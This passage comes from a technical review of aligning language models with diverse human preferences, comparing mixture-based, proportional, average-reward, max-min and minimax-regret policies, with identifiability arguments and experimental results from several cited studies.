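The third option improved EM-DPO's accuracy for the two personalities where the theory predicts it should, by 6.9 percentage points for the first and 3.4 for the second. For the third personality, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and the single policy did better than EM-DPO with or without the third option. This makes sense because pooled comparisons reveal only the third personality, so a single policy can concentrate on it.

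Chidambaram and colleagues write that EM-DPO with three options performed best on both accuracy and reward gap, but their figures do not fully support this. It was not the most accurate method for the third personality, and its reward gap for the first (0.152) was smaller than that of simple clustering with three options (0.246) or even two (0.222).

Clustering is a misleading comparison, however, because it grouped annotators by the text of the phrases they had chosen. It would have produced clusters with opposite tastes even if everyone had chosen at random, so its results for the opposed personalities are not evidence that it found real types.

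EM-DPO's average accuracy, weighted by the personalities' shares, was 58.0% with two options and 60.4% with three, compared with 74.4% for training with the true personalities, so the third option closed only about 15% of the gap. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in each choice, since clustering improved a little too. If each figure was computed from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the experiment's settings, its standard error is about three points, and only the largest of the three differences between the versions of EM-DPO is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment is consistent with the theorem but suggests that identifiability removes only one of several obstacles to recovering the types.

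### First-choice shares have the same problem

Grouping voters by first choice has the same problem, because pooled comparisons hide the groups that Kim and colleagues want to treat fairly as much as they hide any latent type. In the earlier example, two voters who rank the options A, B, C and C, B, A produce the same pooled comparisons as two who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, even though the first choices are A and C in one pair and B and C in the other.

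Comparisons do set limits on the groups' sizes. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each rival, so A's first-choice share cannot exceed the lowest share that A wins against any rival. Kim and colleagues use this upper limit for every response. In the two-type population, working through the six possible rankings gives the lower limits too:

| Response | True first-choice share | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
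|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.3% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 8.3% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 0% | 41.7% |

Even if a developer knew exactly how often people choose each option over each other option, they could not tell whether A is the favourite of half the population or of one person in twelve.

This limits what any method can guarantee. A third pair of voters, who rank the responses A, C, B and B, C, A, also splits evenly on every pair of responses. A method that uses only pair shares must assign the same probabilities for all three pairs of voters, and at least one response gets no more than a third. In two of the three cases, half the voters rank that response first, so no such method can guarantee every group more than two-thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues state the general limit as 2/M for M responses, which is a fifth when there are ten.

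A mixture can sometimes supply the missing first-choice shares. If there really are two Bradley-Terry types and at least five responses, the pair shares almost always determine the types, and the types' strengths then give the first-choice shares. But the extra information comes from the model's assumptions, so it is safer to ask each voter for a favourite among all the responses. Counting the answers then gives the group sizes, even where the types remain unknown, as in the two populations with identical rankings.

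### What recorded labels add

If a developer records each voter's country or age, the members and sizes of the groups are known, which removes that part of the identifiability problem. The problem of favourites can remain within a group, since voters who rank A, B, C and voters who rank C, B, A may live in the same country. Surveying each group directly on the relevant question avoids that problem too.

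Labels can also make latent types recoverable. Suppose again that 80% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones are A-leaning, and that age affects only these weights and not the types' strengths. Single comparisons then give three pair shares for each age group:

| Choice | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| A over C | 0.714 | 0.429 |
| B over C | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Each age group's column is a point in three dimensions. Both points are weighted averages of the two types' points, so all four lie on one line, which the age groups' points determine. Each type's point must also satisfy the Bradley-Terry rule that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Along the line, this rule is a cubic equation with three solutions. Two are the true types, and the third lies between the age groups, so it cannot be an endpoint of a mixture that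 contains them both. The age labels therefore make the types identifiable from single comparisons of only three responses, whereas without them even unlimited comparisons leave a two-dimensional set of alternatives.

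## What policy each representation leads to

A developer who recovers the types and their shares exactly still has to decide what the trained system should do, whereas a group-level distribution already determines how often the system gives each response.

The developer with a mixture can train a separate policy for each type. If one policy must serve everyone, it can maximise the average reward, maximise the reward of the worst-off type, or minimise the largest regret, which is the reward a type loses by not having its own policy. For the two-type population, the table compares these options with two proportional policies, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rewards are logarithms of strengths, so each type's favourite response has a reward of 1.79 and its least-liked response has a reward of 0.

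| Policy | A | B | C | Reward, A-leaning | Reward, C-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each type | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Best average, best for worst-off type, or smallest regret | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| First-choice shares | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.294 | 1.02 | 0.91 |

The three objectives for a shared policy lead to the same choice here only because both types like B fairly well. If B had a strength of 2 instead of 3, always giving A would produce the best average, while giving A and C half the time each would be best under the other two objectives.

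### A separate policy for each type

For type k, the developer looks for the policy π_k with the highest value of

average of r_k under π_k − β × (distance from the starting model)

The type's mixing weight does not appear, so a small type gets its own policy, as a large one does, though with less data to train it. The difficulty is in choosing a policy for a particular user. In the two-type population, a user who compares A with C picks their type's favourite six times out of seven. A system that gives users whichever response they picked gets an average reward of 1.54, which is 63% of the way from the reward for always giving B to the reward for knowing every user's type.

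Chidambaram and colleagues matched simulated annotators from four countries with the policies that suited them best, but this raised overall accuracy only slightly. Accuracy weighted by each country's share of annotators was 74.2% for EM-DPO, 74.1% for simple clustering and 73.9% for a single DPO policy. Accuracy rose most for the British annotators, who were only 15% of the total, with a gain of about three percentage points under EM-DPO.

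### The best average reward

A developer who wants one policy for everyone can weight the types by their shares and maximise

sum over types k of α_k × (average of r_k under π) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(average reward/β). In the two-type population, the average rewards are 1.08 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.72 for C. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three equally often, the policy gives B 55% of the time, A 44% and C 1%.

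A small type affects this policy in proportion to its share and the size of its reward gaps. With no penalty, the policy always gives B when the A-leaning share is between 39% and 61%, and always gives A when it is higher. Reward gaps are also an odd measure of how much people care, because in the Bradley-Terry model they reflect how consistently people choose. Someone who chooses A over C 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6, and someone who does so six times out of seven has a gap of 1.79, even if the second person would be more upset to get C. For people who always choose according to a fixed ranking, the gaps are infinite and the average is undefined.

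The main argument for the average is that it ranks the responses in the same order whatever constant is added to each type's rewards. A sound way of combining the rewards should have this property, because the Bradley-Terry model determines them only up to such a constant. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards for a response (plus a constant) has it. The weights need not be population shares. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weight for each person as the natural default but call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question".

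Ordinary DPO does not maximise this average, because its rewards follow the Borda order. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, at 0.502 against 0.499 for each of the others, so DPO favours them even though two of the three types much prefer another length.

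The Borda order also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with respondents grouped by political leaning. On 306 questions, changing how often the answers appeared could change their Borda order, and on 136 it could change which answer came first. The survey responses were real, but the researchers inferred the rewards from the groups' answers and calculated the comparisons.

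Anonymous comparisons do not determine even the order of the average rewards, as Shirali and colleagues prove for two or more types. They propose two remedies. The modest one adds a correction for disagreement to DPO's predicted choice probability:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ''(d) × V

Here d is the average reward gap between A and B, V is the variance of that gap across types, and σ'' is the second derivative of σ. Estimating V requires pairs of answers from the same annotator, but the developer does not have to know anyone's type.

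The other remedy collects a label from every type on every pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one A-leaning and one C-leaning annotator compare A with B. Both choose A with probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and both choose B with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The odds of agreeing on A rather than B are therefore 2 to 3, and the logarithm of these odds equals the sum of the two types' reward gaps. A model fitted to the agreed pairs learns the average reward of equally common types, but the method discards 58% of the pairs in this example. With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that every loss of this general kind that finds the right policy must ignore pairs on which types disagree.

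They tested the agreement method on chatbot responses with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on agreed labels ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the order of the true average reward, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison favors the method because the researchers redrew the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people. Where types are known, Shirali and colleagues suggest the more practical route of training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data.

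### The worst-off type

Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that a shared policy should instead help whichever type it serves worst. Their objective, which they call egalitarian, is to maximise

smallest over types k of (average of r_k under π) − β × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest value and updates the policy to raise that type's reward. It does not use the mixing weights, so a type with 1% of the population counts as much as one with 99%. In the version of the two-type population where B has a strength of 2, the policy gives C half the time even if only one annotator in a hundred is C-leaning. If the C-leaning type is an artefact of the fit, half the responses serve a group that doesn't exist.

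This objective also fails the test of added constants. Multiplying all the C-leaning type's strengths by 10 leaves its choices unchanged but adds 2.3 to each of its rewards. The A-leaning type is then always the worse off, and the policy changes from always B to always A. A developer therefore has to set a zero point for each type, but the comparisons provide no evidence of where it should be. A noise component like the one in the Irish election polls can also leave the objective with nothing to maximise. If every response has reward 0 for that component and no type's reward is below 0, the minimum is 0 under every policy.

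The experiments do show the harm that the method is meant to prevent. Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on the combined choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by 10 to 1, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

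They then compared the trained policies with the starting model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. On three datasets, the max-min policy won 56% to 60% of comparisons by the standards of the group that was the minority in the unequal data. A single-reward policy won 45% to 46% when trained on the 10-to-1 data and 52% to 54% when trained on equal groups. The policy trained on equal groups is the fairer comparison, because the max-min method had also learned its types from equal groups. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the max-min policy's advantage of two to eight points over that policy is uncertain.

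### The smallest worst-case regret

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem of added constants by measuring what each type loses:

regret of type k = (average of r_k under π_k) − (average of r_k under π)

Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, because both terms shift equally. The shared policy minimises the largest regret of any type, with negative values counted as zero, plus the usual penalty for distance from the starting model. A noise component has no regret under any policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. A small type with real preferences still counts as much as a large one. People who choose more consistently get more influence, as they do in the average, because their larger reward gaps lead to larger regrets.

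Minimising regret directly would require generating text from the shared policy throughout training and comparing it with every type's policy. Chidambaram and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation. They give each type a weight w_k, and weight each annotator by the sum over types of w_k times the annotator's responsibility for that type. They then train on a few batches with weighted DPO, measure each type's regret and raise the weights of types with high regret. All types start with equal weights, so the first round is ordinary DPO on everyone's comparisons. Population shares therefore still matter, because a small type has little influence on training until its weight has grown.

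The approximation was tested on the simulated annotators from four countries and on those with three opposed personalities:

| Data | Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Regret aggregation | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| | Types' policies in equal proportion | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
| | One DPO policy | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Personalities | Regret aggregation | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 |
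| | Types' policies in equal proportion | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| | One DPO policy | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 |

Compared with a single DPO policy, aggregation cut the largest regret by 46% on the country data and 17% on the personality data, where it slightly increased the fourth type's regret. The table's columns appear to be fitted types, because there are four for the personality data, which had only three personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues nevertheless describe the country columns as Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The regrets are also calculated from rewards implied by the fitted policies, so a regret of zero means that the shared policy does as well as a type's own policy under the reward implied by the type's own policy. Real annotators of that type might disagree.

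Some objectives fall between the average and the minimum. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, maximise the sum over people of w_i × U_i^ρ / ρ, where U_i is person i's utility (plus a small constant) and w_i is a weight the developer chooses. The sum is a weighted average when ρ is 1 and approaches the max-min objective as ρ becomes very negative. They use it to decide whose feedback to collect when an AI model labels the remaining comparisons. Utility here is the accuracy of the labels for person i, so it has a natural zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack.

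### Probability in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues do not use rewards at all. They start from the upper bound that pair shares place on each response's first-choice share:

u(y) = smallest over rivals z of P(y over z)

In the two-type population, the bounds are 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.417 for C. The policy divides each response's bound by their total, 1.417, to get probabilities of 0.353, 0.353 and 0.294. The true first-choice shares are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so A's supporters get 88% of their proportional share, B's get 118% and C's get 98%.

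No group's share exceeds its bound, so every group gets at least 1/1.417, or 71%, of its proportional share. The developer can calculate this guarantee without knowing the true shares. The bounds of any two responses add up to at most 1, because the shares of comparisons they win against each other add up to 1. For any M responses, the bounds therefore add up to at most M/2, so every group gets at least 2/M of its proportional share. No method that uses only pair shares can guarantee more.

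Kim and colleagues state their aims as two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires that

probability of y ≥ α × (share of people who rank y first)

where α is positive and may depend on the population. Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can push up its favourite by misreporting its preferences. Under their policy, a group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. The real danger is often smaller. In the two-type population, A's supporters do best by all claiming to rank B last, which lowers B's bound from 0.50 to 0.30 and slightly raises C's. A's probability then rises from 35% to 41%, about the 40% that its supporters' numbers would justify.

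The first axiom conflicts with Condorcet consistency, a popular majority principle that requires a response to always win if it beats every rival by a majority. In the earlier example with colours, blue beats red and green by three votes to two. A majority rule must therefore always give blue, so the two voters who prefer red never get it. The proportional policy has bounds of 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, which add up to 1, so it reproduces the first-choice shares exactly.

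A developer can compromise by making the probabilities proportional to u(y) × e^(s × u(y)). Setting s = 0 gives the proportional policy. As s grows, the policy increasingly favours the response with the highest bound, which is the majority winner if there is one. For the colours, s = 10 gives blue 92% of the time and red 8%.

A very small type has little effect on the proportional policy. If only 1% of annotators were C-leaning, the policy would give C 13% of the time, mostly because A-leaning annotators sometimes rank it first. This protects the system against spurious types but offers little to a real minority of that size. In the original population, the policy is also worse for both types, on average, than always giving B, so someone who wants to maximise satisfaction would reject it. Its defenders can reply that the comparison depends on rewards, which reflect how consistently annotators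 choose as well as how strongly they feel, and that a system that always gives the compromise never gives people their favourite if it is something else.

### Films, colours and simulated readers

The film experiment used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people from MovieLens, a film-rating service. In each of 50 runs, Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings and trained each method on them. They measured how often people preferred a film from the policy to one chosen at random, and the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its first-choice share:

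| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional policy, s = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional policy, large s | 0.778 | 0 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, on average. The proportional policy guaranteed every group nearly half its share, but it won only 60% of comparisons with random films. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the compromise with s = 1.

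The bounds were loose, averaging 0.189 when the average first-choice share among 20 films must be 0.05. They add up to almost four times the true total and guarantee each group only about 26% of its share, although Kim and colleagues call the estimate meaningfully tight. In practice, the policy did better than this guarantee.

For language models, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One dataset had ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The others used GPT-4.1 to represent groups who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles of answer. The win rates are against the model before training:

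| Data | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional, s = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| | Proportional, s = 1 | 0.843 | 0.000 |
| | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Proportional, s = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | Proportional, s = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

On colours with ten responses, the exact policy gives every group at least 2/10 of its share, but the lowest ratio measured for the trained model was 0.088. Noisy estimates of the bounds and imperfect training probably caused the shortfall. On expertise, the proportional policy barely differed from DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker effects on the last two datasets to noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the responses.

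### Average welfare when the types are unknown

Even a developer who cares only about average welfare may be unable to achieve it with anonymous comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare this can cost. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(b × (utility of A − utility of B))

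A large b means that users almost always choose the response they like better. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

This happens because, on the logistic curve, each unit of utility changes the choice probability most when the utility gap between the responses is small. Many mild preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones in the vote shares, even when the strong ones add up to more utility.

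Suppose b = 5 and about 2.5% of users get utility 1 from response A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from A. The group sizes can be chosen so that every pair of responses splits evenly, in which case the comparisons don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other response, which matches D at b = 5. This population is a mixture of two types, and welfare is lost because the types can't be recovered. Gölz and colleagues note that with two or more comparisons per user, a method could in principle use the correlation between a user's answers to find A.

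Nash learning achieves the optimal bound D. In the two-type population, b is log 6, or 1.79, so D is 1.25. Nash learning would therefore get at least 80% of the best average utility, even if the developer knew nothing about types. Actual losses can be smaller than this worst case. If utility is proportional to reward, always giving B is best in this population, and the population-proportional policy gets 89% of B's average utility.

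For standard RLHF without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of D² on distortion and show that for large b the distortion is at least about b, twice the optimum. The penalty can make distortion much higher if the comparisons come from a different mix of responses than the starting model produces. In an example with three responses and b = 5 again, a minority of 2.5% gets utility 1 from B and nothing from A or C, while the majority gets 1 from C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B. B beats C in 3.1% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.0%, so if nearly all comparisons include C, the fitted model gives B a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never produces C, the trained policy is effectively limited to A and B, and it produces B although A's average utility is nearly eight times higher. In examples like this, the distortion grows exponentially with b.

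Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF can avoid this exponential loss. They analyse a version that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. According to Brodkey and colleagues' summary, the distortion is at most a constant times b if both responses in each comparison come from the starting model. Nash learning has the same order of growth in b, though the constant may differ. A developer can therefore prevent much of the damage by choosing which responses annotators compare, without modelling how the annotators disagree.

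### When the groups are known

These welfare results all concern a single policy for everyone, and even the best such policy can give a lower average utility than separate policies for each group. If half the users value only A and the other half value only B, no shared policy gives an average utility above one half. A system that knows each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1.

The algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026 uses known group memberships to guarantee distortion D, given enough data, for every group at once. It compares each group's outcome with what the best single distribution over responses for that group would achieve. Reducing the largest loss, by contrast, gives the developer no reason to help a group while another is worse off. In the regret table, for example, reducing the fourth personality type's regret of 1.74 would not lower the maximum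 while the second type's regret is 3.44.

In the coffee experiment, worst-group distortion was 1.08 for the group-based policy, 1.12 for an untrained policy that chose coffees at random, and 1.28 for Nash learning. Both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average welfare above the random policy's but left several groups worse off. The group-based method still had lower distortion than Nash learning when the simulated comparisons were noisier (1.09 and 1.27 at b = 4). It needs to know users' group memberships during training and afterwards, while a mixture needs several answers from each person to assign them to a type.

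These experiments do not show whether types or groups lead to better policies. Chidambaram and colleagues come closest to a direct test by comparing fitted types with true countries on the same annotators. Accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, was 74.2% for the types and 74.8% for the countries. But those annotators were simulated from national polls, which favours dividing them by country. Kim and colleagues used real film rankings and Brodkey and colleagues used real coffee ratings, but neither study included a policy based on a fitted mixture.

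The coffee data could support a fairer test. The 3,369 respondents in the main analysis rated all four coffees, so their ratings provide favourites and approximate utilities as well as comparisons, and the dataset also records traits such as age. Researchers could convert the ratings to rankings and fit two Plackett-Luce types, since four options are enough to identify them. They could then use held-out respondents' ratings to compare the resulting policies with proportional and group-based ones, measuring average utility, how well each policy serves the worst-served group, and how closely it matches first choices.
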